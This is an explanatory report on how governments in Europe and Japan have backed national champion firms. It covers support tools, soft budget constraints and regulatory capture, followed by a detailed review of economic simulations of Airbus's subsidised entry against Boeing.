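# National champions in Europe and Japan: their industrial record, their capture risks and what they suggest for frontier AI labs

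## What national champions are and how states support them

A national champion is a firm that a government favours over its rivals because it wants the country to have a leader in that industry. Well-known examples are Airbus, the European aircraft maker; Groupe Bull, the French computer maker; and the British and French manufacturers of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In Japan, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guided a whole group of computer and chip makers. Backing champions is one part of industrial policy, which is state action meant to change which industries or firms grow. DG Trésor's *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies*, a French Treasury study of eight countries between 1945 and 2000, found that most of them had intervened in chosen sectors, with France concentrating on a small number of large firms. Some of those firms became world leaders, and others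 absorbed public money for years. Their record bears on what would happen if governments gave the same favour to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Politicians use the term loosely. Maincent and Navarro, two economists at the European Commission, complained in *A Policy for Industrial Champions* (2006) that no advocate of champions had clearly defined it. Some meant large firms, which favours mergers. Others meant excellent firms of any size, or a national presence in "strategic" sectors, a word that had come to cover almost any industry with many jobs. The definition above avoids this disagreement because it depends on what the state does and why, so a small firm or a failing one can still be a champion.

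A national champion can be state-owned or private, and not every state-owned firm is a champion. A state-owned postal service that exists to deliver letters, for example, is not one. Brazil's government founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994. South Korea's government supported Hyundai, a family-owned conglomerate, at every step of its expansion. The Embraer and Hyundai examples come from a background note by the economist David Spector and two colleagues in the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009).

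A regulated monopoly such as a local water company is not a national champion. It has no rivals in its territory, and the state mainly tries to hold down its prices. It can become a champion, though. Maincent and Navarro describe European utilities that used a sheltered home market as a base for expanding into neighbouring countries.

Champion policy also differs from general support for industry. The OECD's *Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) separates horizontal measures, such as a research tax credit open to every firm, from targeted ones that only some firms can get. Champion policy is the most targeted kind, since the help goes to a single firm. The distinction can be a fine one, as Finland shows. In 1993 its government named information technology, rather than a single firm, as promising, and it paid for education and for research through competitive programmes. Nokia's breakthrough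 in that field came a few years later, and by 1999 the company accounted for 35 per cent of Finnish business research.

### The tools

The simplest form of support is a grant or a cheap loan. In the aircraft industry this is usually launch aid, a government loan to develop a new model, repaid through a levy on each sale. The state recovers all its money only if enough aircraft sell. Between 1945 and 1974 Britain spent £1.5 billion, at 1974 prices, on developing civil aircraft and engines. It got back £0.14 billion, about 9%, according to the OECD note of 2009.

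Public purchasing gives a firm both revenue and a first customer. The United States, which by reputation has no industrial policy, has awarded government contracts to firms such as IBM, Boeing and Lockheed, which *Industrial Policy for the 21st Century* (Terzi, Singh and Sherwood, 2022) calls American national champions. It is hard to say how much of this is support, because a government needs computers and aircraft anyway. A contract supports a firm only to the extent that a rival would have offered better terms. A state can also make others do the buying. In 1975, during a slump in world shipping, South Korea's president ordered the country's refineries to carry their oil in Korean-owned tankers, which brought work to Hyundai's shipyard.

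Import barriers keep foreign goods out or make them more expensive. From 1980 to 1985 the European Community ran a crisis cartel in steel, with production quotas and minimum prices at home, and persuaded 17 exporting countries to limit their sales to it. These measures protected a whole industry, but where one firm dominates the home market, almost all the benefit of such barriers goes to that firm.

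Governments can also let firms merge when competition law would forbid it. In 2002 the German energy company E.ON wanted to take over Ruhrgas, a gas supplier. The Cartel Office ruled against the merger, and the Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, also opposed it. The government approved it anyway, arguing that it would make energy supply more secure (Armin Riess and Timo Välilä, *An industrial policy for Europe?*, European Investment Bank, 2006).

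A shareholding gives the state a direct say in how the firm is run. In 1967 Britain bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies outright and combined them into the British Steel Corporation.

Diplomatic help with sales costs governments little and leaves few records. Terzi and colleagues list it among the standing tools of American policy. They note that officials help US companies win contracts from foreign governments and that the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency, finances aerospace and energy sales abroad.

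Lenient oversight is the hardest tool to document because it consists of things officials do not do. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation into the Saudi arms contracts of BAE Systems, the country's largest defence manufacturer, after ministers warned that the inquiry endangered national security. The stated reason was security, but the decision also benefited BAE. As is typical of such cases, outsiders cannot easily tell whether security or the firm's business weighed more.

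Of these tools, only grants, loans and share purchases reliably appear in a budget, so a policy can look cheap because its costs fall outside the budget. Riess and Välilä point out that an approved merger may raise prices at home, which hurts consumers and every domestic firm that buys from the champion.

### The reasons governments give

The most common argument for national champions is that only a large firm can spread the fixed cost of a new aircraft or computer over enough sales to match foreign leaders. According to the 2009 note, this justifies a state-made champion only if four things hold: larger firms are more efficient, markets fail to produce firms that are large enough, firms have too little incentive to merge by themselves, and governments can tell which firms to build up. Spector and his colleagues find weak support for each. Studies of mergers in Europe, the United States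 and Japan from the 1960s to the 1990s show little average gain in value, and many mergers destroyed it. In a 1990 model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, a merger whose only benefit is to move production into lower-cost plants always raises prices, because strong competition would already have closed the higher-cost ones. The model leaves out the pooling of know-how, which may matter most in high technology.

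A related argument is that where unit costs fall with experience, an established foreign firm can undersell any newcomer, and a subsidy can cover the newcomer's early losses. Maincent and Navarro counter with a result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that a firm will enter without help if its eventual profits outweigh its early losses and it can borrow against those profits. The subsidy then only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. The case for aid therefore depends on a further market failure, such as lenders refusing to finance a distant and uncertain return. Another argument for support comes from strategic trade policy, which uses state aid to try to move profits from foreign firms to domestic ones in an industry with few sellers. Airbus is the standard example.

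Another argument for state support is that knowledge spreads to other firms. Engineers change jobs and suppliers learn from demanding customers, so a firm that pays for research captures only part of the benefit and does too little of it. Most economists accept this as a reason to support research, but it is a weaker reason to support one chosen large company. The 2009 note cites evidence that, allowing for size, large firms spread less knowledge to their neighbours than small ones do, perhaps because they need outsiders less, though Nokia's role in Finland suggests the opposite.

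Security of supply matters more when relations between states are bad. DG Trésor found strategic autonomy and sovereignty among the aims of all eight countries in its study. Terzi and colleagues recall that in 2010 China suspended exports of rare earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over islands. Dependence on a foreign supplier can be dangerous, but a national champion may not remove the danger. Riess and Välilä note that most EU countries import much of their energy from outside the Union, and they find it a mystery why a domestic company should deliver that fuel more securely than one from a neighbouring member state.

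Governments seldom list prestige among their official aims, but it helps explain which projects they like. In 2005 President Chirac announced an agency that would pay for the "Airbus or Ariane programmes of tomorrow" (Ariane is the European space rocket). Quaero, a Franco-German search engine meant to challenge Google, was among its first projects. Trade usually benefits both sides, but Riess and Välilä trace the appeal of such schemes to a false analogy in which countries compete as firms do and one side's gain is the other's loss. Their objection is weaker where the aim is military or political power, because a rival's lead can then be a loss.

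### The soft budget constraint

A state that has built up a champion finds it hard to stop paying, whatever its reason for starting. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint, which a firm has when it expects the state to cover its losses. Kornai was describing socialist industry, where loss-making state enterprises "would never shut down" and so hardly responded to prices, according to his colleague Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021). *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) dates the idea to 1976 and disputes the view that it applies only to bailouts of socialist firms. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extends it to market economies and compares it with other commitment problems, in which someone would gain from a binding promise but cannot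 make one that others believe.

In an invented example of the trap, a project has already cost the state 100, needs 50 more, and will yield 60 once finished.

| Choice | Total spent | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop after spending 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Finish | 150 | 60 | −90 |

The state cannot recover the first 100, so only the remaining cost of 50 and the gain of 60 from finishing matter. Since 60 exceeds 50, the state is right to finish, though it loses 90 overall on a project it should never have begun. The firm can count on the state to finish precisely because the state ignores what it has already spent, so this differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which past spending drives the decision to continue.

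Suppose that the firm knew the true figures from the start and keeps 5 per cent of whatever the state spends. It would never propose the project if it had to bear the loss of 90 itself. With the state paying, it earns 7.5, provided that it can start the work before the full cost is known. The firm can also repeat the trick. If the project overruns again after 150 and needs another 50, finishing it still brings in 60 for a further 50, so the state pays again and ends up with a loss of 140.

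To escape this, the state must be willing to refuse the last 50 and lose 100 instead of 90. Refusing costs an extra 10, but it saves 90 if it deters just one later project of the same kind. However, the minister who has to explain the abandoned project rarely benefits from the saving. Refusing is even harder when the firm is a national champion, because there may be no other domestic firm to take over the work.

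Governments have tried to harden the constraint by attaching conditions to their support. South Korea tied export aid to performance, and DG Trésor counts this among the successes. The economist Dani Rodrik, whose work the 2009 note discusses, would limit such subsidies to new activities and a fixed period, and judge them by market results. Yet he also praises the 1975 order that Korean oil be carried in Korean tankers, which helped a firm in trouble. Conditions discipline a firm only if the firm believes the state will let it suffer for missing the target.

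### Regulatory capture

In the example, the firm profits because it knows more than the state and because the state cannot hold out. In regulatory capture, which goes further, a public body comes to serve the firm or industry it is supposed to oversee. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the older view was that states regulate industries to protect the public. A rule that raises a price slightly costs each buyer too little to be worth fighting, but it may be worth millions to a handful of sellers, who can repay politicians with votes and money. Stigler wrote that industries seek from the state cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

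That list overlaps heavily with the tools of champion policy. A government that backs a champion openly grants it much of what Stigler's industries had to lobby for, so favourable treatment alone does not prove capture. Capture begins when officials stop carrying out a duty they still formally have, such as inspecting the firm, controlling its costs or ending support that no longer serves its purpose. The policy can also create its own lobby. The 2009 note cites Concorde as a project that civil servants and businessmen with a stake in it kept going after its economic basis had gone.

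Shared staff are one way a national champion can gain influence over the ministry that oversees it. Even an honest official who hopes for a later job at the firm has a reason not to offend it, especially since few other employers exist when the industry has only one large domestic firm. In France, graduates of the same few state engineering schools have long filled senior posts in both ministries and large industrial firms, and people with the same training tend to see the same problems and excuse the same failures. Exchanging staff also gives ministries expertise they need, since officials can hardly judge an aircraft or chip maker if none of them has ever built an aircraft or a chip.

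Officials also depend on the firm for information. Maincent and Navarro observe that a government seldom knows how large a subsidy must be to change what a firm does, or whether one payment will be enough. The firm knows more and has an incentive to mislead officials. A ministry can check the costs and estimates of several domestic producers against each other, but not once they have been merged into a single champion.

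A third route opens when one ministry both promotes an industry and regulates it. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both the development and the safety of civil nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the two tasks to separate agencies. The Ruhrgas merger was a milder case, in which the economics ministry could overrule the competition authority. Even honest officials in such a position may go easy on the firm, because a strict finding would count as a failure of their own policy.

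Capture is therefore easier to suspect than to prove. A decision that benefits the firm may come from captured officials, or from honest ones who believe that the firm's success serves the country. Internal documents can help to distinguish the two, as can comparing how the same body treated a similar firm that the state did not favour. Rodrik cautions against treating the risk of capture as a reason to end state support, since lobbying also distorts public education and hardly anyone concludes that the state should stop paying for schools.

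### Why the record is hard to read

Supporters of national champions usually cite Airbus, Embraer and Hyundai, while critics cite Concorde and the computer makers that were supposed to challenge IBM: Bull in France, ICL in Britain and Olivetti in Italy. These cases are famous because they turned out very well or very badly. Firms with middling results are left out of the discussion, so counting well-known examples cannot give the success rate. The OECD paper of 2024 illustrates how a single case can give a badly wrong impression of a loan programme. Critics of industrial policy often mention Solyndra, a solar panel start-up that went bankrupt about two years after the US Department of Energy guaranteed it a loan of $535 million. Tesla received approval for a similar loan in the same year as that guarantee and repaid it four years later.

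Champions also differ from other firms before they receive support, which can distort comparisons. Spector and his colleagues raise this problem with older studies of mergers. If firms merge more often when their prospects are poor, comparing them with the rest of their industry makes mergers look worse than they are. Governments likewise rescue firms that are already failing, which lowers the average performance of champions, and back firms that are already succeeding, which raises it. One study of Britain in the 1960s and 1970s concluded that "picking winners" had in practice meant spending huge sums on ailing companies. Poor results from such a policy are weak evidence of how support affects a healthy firm.

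Both difficulties arise because no one can observe what would have happened without the support. Britain let foreign companies buy its entire car industry, and car exports rose from 837,000 to 1,315,000 vehicles a year between 1995 and 2005. This shows that an industry can outlive its national champions, but not how a protected British firm would have fared over the same years. The same problem arises on a larger scale in East Asia, where several countries combined heavy intervention with very fast growth. Sceptics attribute the growth to other causes, such as high investment and good schooling.

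Five kinds of evidence can help assess state support for national champions, but each has limits. Economic models use assumptions about costs and demand to estimate what would have happened without the support, so their answers are only as good as those assumptions. Programme histories follow decisions and money in detail and can show why a project went on, but each covers one case, usually a famous one. Statistical studies compare many firms or countries and can measure average effects, provided that the researchers account for how governments choose whom to help. Rulings by courts and trade bodies rest on tested evidence and often on confidential accounts, but judges decide whether support broke a rule, not whether it was worth the money. Official inquiries can compel testimony and open files, which makes them the best source on capture, but governments rarely order one until something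 has gone wrong.

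## Models and simulations of Airbus

Economists have simulated the aircraft market with and without Airbus to estimate what its public funding achieved. Most of their models date from 1987 to 1995, before anyone knew how well the company would do, so its later history is a partial check on them.

### From the 1967 agreement to parity with Boeing

In the 1960s American firms dominated the market for passenger jets. European manufacturers competed with one another for orders in small home markets, and deliveries by British and French firms fell by half between 1960 and 1967, according to *How Airbus took off* (2025), a history of the company in the magazine Works in Progress. In July 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to develop a twin-engined airliner for 250 to 300 passengers. They expected it to cost $532 million. France and Britain would each pay 37.5 per cent and West Germany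 the rest, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy.

Britain left the project after the partners replaced the planned Rolls-Royce engine with a cheaper American one, and France and Germany each raised their share to half. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on to build the wings, partly funded by a German loan. In 1970 the partners formed Airbus Industrie, a consortium in which each national firm made its own part of the aircraft while central management ran design, purchasing and marketing. Britain later rejoined with a smaller stake.

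Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974, just after the oil shock had pushed up airlines' costs. Airbus delivered 4 that year and only 15 in 1978. Deliveries then rose to 46 in 1982, when Boeing introduced its rival 767, and fell to 21 in 1983. These figures come from Baldwin and Krugman's *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988), the first simulation described below. To win an American customer, Airbus let Eastern Airlines try four aircraft in 1977 for one dollar. According to Works in Progress, no normal private company could have made this offer. Eastern became a customer, and its chief executive championed the aircraft in the United States.

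Airbus needed a family of aircraft, because airlines disliked buying a model whose parts, maintenance and pilot training did not fit the rest of their fleet, and the governments backing it kept paying for one. The A320, a narrow-bodied jet for 150 to 180 passengers, followed in 1988. It was the first airliner with full digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers rather than cables pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Smaller and larger versions shared its cockpit, so airlines could fly a mixed fleet with the same crews.

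Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after it was founded. McDonnell Douglas, then the third large maker, merged with Boeing in 1997. Airbus first overtook Boeing in 2003, with 305 deliveries to Boeing's 281, and in 2022 it delivered 661 aircraft to Boeing's 480. Its double-decker A380 was a very expensive failure that never came close to recovering its development cost of $25 billion.

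### How launch aid divides the risk

*Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry* (Klepper, 1994) reports that European governments had paid at least $11–12 billion to support Airbus by about 1990, and that some American estimates reached $20 billion. Most of the money went into launching new models. A firm must repay a bank loan whether or not its aircraft sells, but it repays launch aid only through a levy on each sale, so the state bears much of the loss if the aircraft fails.

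In an invented example, a government lends $1,000 million and collects $4 million on every aircraft delivered. Deliveries begin in the sixth year and continue evenly for ten years. The last column of the table shows the value of the repayments on the day of the loan, at 5 per cent interest.

| Aircraft sold | Total repaid ($ million) | Value on the day of the loan ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 242 |
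| 250 | 1,000 | 605 |
| 420 | 1,680 | 1,016 |

With 250 sales the government gets all its money back, but by waiting so long for it without interest, it gives the firm almost $400 million. To break even at 5 per cent, it needs about 413 sales and a levy that continues after the original sum has been repaid. This helps to explain why Europe and the United States argued for so long without addressing each other's claims. European governments said that they expected full repayment, while Boeing said that no commercial lender would have backed the A300.

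Baldwin and Krugman describe the arrangement as nominally debt but close to equity in substance, since Airbus repays only if it does well. The comparison is slightly loose, because a shareholder has a claim on profits, whereas a levy depends on sales and is due even on an aircraft sold at a loss.

Launch aid lets a firm build riskier aircraft than it would with its own money, because failure costs it less. But it gives the firm little reason to cut prices once production has started, since the levy that repays the aid adds to the cost of each aircraft. A payment for every aircraft produced would encourage the firm to cut prices. Germany moved towards such a payment in 1989, when Daimler-Benz took over the German partner in Airbus and obtained a government guarantee against a weak dollar. Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, so the guarantee would raise what the company earned on each sale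 when the dollar was weak. Klepper put the guarantee's cost for 1990 at about 240 million marks.

### Strategic trade policy

A government might pay such subsidies even if it cared only about national income. Strategic trade policy is most tempting where unit costs fall so far with scale that the world has room for only one profitable producer, which then earns much more than a normal return. James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed the theory in papers published in 1983 and 1985, and *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) reduced it to a table about a 150-seat airliner. An American firm and a European firm each choose whether to build the aircraft. Krugman assumes that neither America nor Europe buys any, so each side's only interest is its own firm's profit.

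| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Krugman gives Boeing a head start. Once Boeing has committed to building the aircraft, Airbus would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Now suppose that, before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 to build the aircraft. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing builds and 110 if it does not, so it enters either way. Boeing, knowing that it would lose 5 by building, stays out. Europe pays 10 and Airbus earns 110, a net gain of 100 that would otherwise have gone to America.

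Small changes to the example reverse this result. If America also offers a subsidy of 10, both firms build and each earns 5 after the subsidy. Each government has paid 10, so both countries are worse off by 5 than if neither firm had entered. The result also depends on numbers that European officials could hardly know. Suppose Boeing would earn 5 rather than lose 5 with both firms in the market, perhaps because of its longer experience. Boeing then builds whether or not Airbus does, and Airbus earns 5 after the subsidy. Europe loses 5 overall instead of gaining 100, because its officials misjudged one figure for a foreign firm by 10.

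Brander and Spencer's 1985 paper covers a less extreme case, in which both firms are in the market and each chooses its output taking the other's as given (Cournot competition). In another invented example, each aircraft costs 40 to make, and the price is 160 minus the total number of aircraft the two firms sell. A subsidy leads the European firm to produce more, which lowers the price, so the American firm produces less. The table gives each side's profit after deducting what its government spent.

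| | Europe | America | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 1,600 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Europe alone pays 30 per aircraft | 1,800 | 900 | 70 |
| Both pay 24 per aircraft | 1,152 | 1,152 | 64 |

The subsidy of 30 is Europe's best choice if America does not react. If America does react, both governments end up paying 24, each as its best reply to the other, and both are much worse off than when they began. Only the foreign airlines gain, because they pay less for aircraft. Neither government wants to stop alone, because the other would then take a larger share of the market.

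Even the one-sided gain depends on how firms compete. In 1986 Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman examined the same problem for firms that set prices instead of quantities. In that model, a subsidy leads the European firm to cut its price, and the American firm cuts its price in response, so much of the European taxpayers' money goes to foreign buyers. Europe should instead tax its exports, because a higher European price lets the American firm raise its price too, and both firms then earn more. A government therefore needs to know how the two firms compete before it can choose between a subsidy and a tax.

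Aircraft makers do not fit either version neatly. Airlines negotiate each order separately, including financing, spare parts and options on later aircraft, so a firm has no fixed price to set. Baldwin and Krugman therefore chose the quantity version, though they admit that rejecting the price version falls well short of justifying it. Krugman concluded from the theory that economics no longer proves free trade to be the best policy, but that it remains a "reasonable rule of thumb".

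### Simulating the A300

In Krugman's table, Airbus keeps Boeing out of the market, but Boeing entered despite the A300. Any gain to Europe therefore had to come from something other than a monopoly. To look for such a gain, Baldwin and Krugman simulated the market in which the A300 and the 767 competed, first with Airbus and then without it.

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, both aircraft cost $1.5 billion to develop, and airlines regard them as interchangeable. The cost of building one more aircraft falls with experience according to c = hK^(−0.2), where K is the number built so far and h is a constant for each firm. Each doubling of K lowers the cost by about 13 per cent. Airbus pays for development in 1974 but makes no significant sales until 1979. Boeing pays in 1982 and delivers that year, and both sell until 1998. To represent the state's role, they assume that Airbus accepts whatever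 return makes entry just worthwhile, down to zero, while Boeing requires 5 per cent.

They then adjusted the unknown costs until the model matched the market of 1984, when airlines bought 48 aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had 39.6 per cent of sales. The model matched only if Airbus's production costs were 17.2 per cent above Boeing's for the same number of aircraft. In the central case, Airbus loses money on the A300 even if its owners ask for no return. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the loss is $1.47 billion in 1974 dollars, far below the $10–12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested.

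In the simulation without Airbus, Boeing has a monopoly from 1982 and charges $69 million per aircraft in 1984 instead of $50 million. Airlines that would have bought an A300 between 1979 and 1981 wait for the 767. The effect of Airbus's entry is the difference between the two simulations, given here in billions of 1974 dollars discounted at 5 per cent. The gain to buyers is consumer surplus, the difference between what an aircraft is worth to them and what they pay.

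| | Europe | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to buyers | +1.43 | +2.30 | +1.81 |
| Cost of subsidy or lost profit | −1.47 | −5.28 | 0 |
| Net effect | −0.04 | −2.98 | +1.81 |

Europe roughly breaks even, and the world as a whole loses about $1.2 billion. The paper calls the project a policy of beggaring both one's neighbour and oneself. Almost all of the subsidy's benefit came through lower prices, which Krugman's table leaves out by assuming that neither side buys the aircraft. Airlines outside Europe received most of that benefit, although European taxpayers paid for it.

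That verdict is less firm for Europe than for the United States. With a discount rate of 3 per cent instead of 5, Europe gains about $0.6 billion, and at 10 per cent it loses about $0.9 billion. In an alternative simulation where airlines cannot postpone their purchases, Europe gains about $1 billion even at 5 per cent. The gain comes largely from having a wide-bodied aircraft of this size three years earlier. Baldwin and Krugman doubt that the three years could have been worth so much.

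How buyers respond to prices matters even more. With a demand elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent price rise lowers sales by 2 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.57, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion. If it is 2.5, the subsidy costs around $2 billion and they gain about $1 billion. Nobody had measured this elasticity, and most of the paper's figure is a guess of between 1 and 2 for switching to other types of aircraft. The rest is the paper's estimate of the elasticity of demand for air travel, 2.85, multiplied by the one-fifth share of aircraft in airlines' costs.

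### Simulating the whole family

Airbus officials argued that the A300 was a poor test, because Airbus would earn its return only once it could offer a full range of aircraft. Klepper tested this claim with a model of sales from 1987 to 2006 in three markets: narrow-bodied aircraft, medium-range wide-bodies and long-range wide-bodies. Baldwin and Krugman had inferred that Airbus was less efficient than Boeing, but Klepper assumes that the two firms have the same technology and differ only in experience. By 1987 Boeing had built 1,070 narrow-bodies in the relevant class, and Airbus none. Experience also carries over between types of aircraft, so a firm that has built about 1,000 aircraft of other types can build the first of a new type for about 30 per cent less than a firm with no experience.

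In this simulation Airbus wins 31 per cent of the market for narrow-bodies, 53 per cent for medium-range wide-bodies and 45 per cent for long-range ones. But its complete family of aircraft does not make up for its late start, and at the end of 2006 it has an accumulated loss of $2.8 billion, while Boeing has earned $45.4 billion.

Klepper compares this outcome with two hypothetical markets without Airbus, one with Boeing as the only producer and the other with two American firms with equal experience. The figures are in billions of 1986 dollars.

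| Effect of Airbus's entry | Europe | North America | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a Boeing monopoly | +7.7 | −95.0 | +13.6 | −73.6 |
| Compared with two established American firms | −3.7 | +10.6 | −1.0 | +5.9 |

Compared with a Boeing monopoly, competition from Airbus leaves buyers $36.8 billion better off and producers $110.4 billion worse off. Part of the lost profit goes to airlines, so it is not a loss to the world as a whole. The rest is waste, because two firms each have to climb the learning curve and build their aircraft at a higher average cost than one firm would. The subsidies pass from European taxpayers to a European company, so they change who gains within Europe but not Europe's total. If governments paid $20 billion, the public would pay about $10 billion more in tax than it gained from cheaper aircraft.

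Compared with a market of two equal American firms, a market with Airbus is better for the United States and worse for Europe. Boeing faces a weaker competitor than it would have had at home, so it sells and earns more, while airlines everywhere pay slightly higher prices. Average costs are lower because the most experienced firm builds most of the aircraft.

Klepper also simulated a subsidy on each sale. If Europe paid 20 per cent of the price of narrow-bodied and long-range aircraft, Airbus's share of the narrow-bodied market would rise from 31 to 60 per cent. Above 22 per cent, the model has no solution with two firms, and Boeing leaves. European governments would be tempted to go that far, but America could stop them cheaply. In one of Klepper's examples, Europe spends $14 billion on such subsidies, and an American subsidy of 3 per cent, costing about $4 billion, restores Boeing's original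 output. Airbus's profits rise by only $10 billion, so Europe is $4 billion worse off. The firm with more experience needs less help, so the government backing the newcomer is in the weaker position.

A 1995 simulation by Damien Neven and Paul Seabright produced a more favourable estimate. They expected the public money in Airbus to earn a comfortable return, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. Seabright (2005) wrote in *National and European Champions* that events appeared to have confirmed this estimate. Buyers gained only modestly in the simulation, because Airbus's entry also weakened McDonnell Douglas and left each firm spreading its costs over fewer aircraft. Seabright concluded that a subsidy war of this kind can make sense for Europe while being self-defeating for the world.

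Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used market data to estimate how airlines choose among wide-bodied aircraft, instead of assuming how buyers respond. They used the estimates to study a 1992 agreement in which the United States and the European Community limited aircraft subsidies. Prices rose by about 3.7 per cent afterwards, and Irwin and Pavcnik calculate that a 5 per cent increase in the makers' cost per aircraft would explain such a rise. This suggests that some of the earlier support had reached airlines as lower prices, contrary to the view that launch aid affects only the decision to enter. However, comparing prices before and after one agreement gives weaker evidence than it appears to, because other influences on aircraft prices may have changed in the same years.

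The paper also projected that the A380 could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from Boeing's 747, depending on the discounts Airbus offered, but would take even more sales from Airbus's own wide-bodied models. A government that counts all sales of a subsidised aircraft as gains from the rival will therefore overestimate how much the subsidy has taken from the rival.

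### How far the results depend on assumptions

Europe's result ranges from a small loss to a clear gain across these studies, mainly because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without Airbus. The greatest uncertainty is whether McDonnell Douglas would have remained a serious competitor. If so, Airbus deserves little credit for breaking up a monopoly. Baldwin and Krugman assume that McDonnell Douglas would not have built a rival to the 767. They point out that its DC-10 and Lockheed's very similar L-1011 had both lost money, and that Lockheed had then stopped making airliners. In a comment on their paper, the World Bank economist Catherine Mann replied that McDonnell Douglas might well have entered if Airbus had not, and that other aircraft types and the second-hand market would have held down Boeing's prices in any case.

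The choice of comparison changes Klepper's estimate of Airbus's effect on the world from a loss of $73.6 billion to a gain of $5.9 billion. Seabright raises a further difficulty: American competition policy would also have been different without Airbus. He thinks it unlikely that the US Justice Department would have let Boeing take over McDonnell Douglas if there had been no European rival. On that view, Airbus both weakened McDonnell Douglas and made it possible for Boeing to absorb it.

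The harm to the world in these models comes mostly from learning by doing, the fall in costs with experience. All the simulations assume that this experience stays inside the firm, which Richard Harris, another commentator on Baldwin and Krugman's paper, considered doubtful. If knowledge spreads between the firms, a second producer wastes less experience and may even lower its rival's costs. Faster learning also makes a monopoly look better. Klepper gives the speed of learning as an elasticity of 0.2 but explains this as a cost reduction of 20 per cent for every doubling of output, which would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.32.

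Airbus also did better than the models implied. Klepper's Airbus shares for the three markets add up to about 42 per cent of all aircraft sold between 1987 and 2006, yet by 2003 Airbus was delivering more aircraft than Boeing. Baldwin and Krugman had to make Airbus 17 per cent more expensive than Boeing to fit the 1984 data. By the mid-1990s Airbus was building aircraft 12–15 per cent more cheaply than Boeing, according to an American Compass case study, which takes the figure from a journalist's book about Boeing. The case study attributes this to European labour law, which made dismissals difficult and so encouraged Airbus to automate and to train its workers. Mann had warned that learning from one generation of aircraft also helps the next. If so, part of the A300's loss was an investment in the A320, and a simulation of the A300 alone omits that benefit.

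Whether the public investment was worthwhile depends heavily on how governments value money in the distant future, even if the commercial outcome was good. The first A300s appeared seven years after the 1967 agreement, and the first operating profit came sixteen years after that. An aircraft programme that returns 7 per cent a year counts as a success if governments could have earned 5 per cent on other projects, but as a loss if they could have earned 10. The choice of comparison rate is partly a judgement about risk. A government can borrow cheaply because taxpayers back its debt, but that does not make an aircraft programme any safer.

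Harris objected to how Baldwin and Krugman used this rate in their model. They did not know the size of the subsidy, so they used the simulation to infer it from the low return that Airbus seemed willing to accept. He would have preferred to give both firms the same rate and enter the subsidy as an explicit sum. He also found it odd to treat Boeing as unsubsidised, given its long association with the American military. If defence contracts paid for some of Boeing's research, a market without Airbus would still have included subsidies.

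Klepper also had trouble modelling demand. Evidence from air travel suggests that airlines buy only slightly fewer aircraft when prices rise, with an elasticity probably below 1. His model has no solution with two competing firms when elasticity is that low, so he assumed a rate of profit and derived the elasticity from it. Heather Hazard, who commented on his paper, noted that the model did not match the industry of 1989 either. The three large makers had orders worth an estimated $133 billion, and such high demand should have brought high profits, but margins remained thin.

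None of the simulations puts a value on independence from American suppliers, the spread of knowledge to other industries or national prestige, all of which European governments cared about. They also leave out the harm that taxes do elsewhere in the economy. Counting the first three would make Airbus look better for Europe and counting the tax harm would make it look worse, but nobody has shown which effect is larger, so whether Europe gained remains uncertain. The models are more reliable on who pays and who gains. In every comparison with a Boeing monopoly, Boeing loses heavily and airlines outside Europe gain without having paid anything.

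### Why Airbus succeeded

The simulations assume an aircraft that airlines want to buy. Many state-backed projects never produced one, and Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to customers. Roger Béteille, who led the A300 programme, spent much of his time finding out what airlines needed. Air France and Lufthansa wanted a smaller aircraft than the planned 300-seater, so he reduced it to between 225 and 250 seats. The smaller version could use a cheaper American engine, which Airbus chose even though the decision drove Britain out of the project. Béteille also made English the working language and banned metric measurements to help sales in the United States. On sales trips there, the company stressed that American parts made up a third of the aircraft's value.

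These choices denied the sponsoring governments some of what politicians usually want from a champion, such as orders for domestic suppliers and visible national credit. Central management could make them because the partners had given it control over design and purchasing. The magazine contrasts this with Unidata, a European computer consortium formed in 1973, whose members each pushed their own technology and which broke up within two years.

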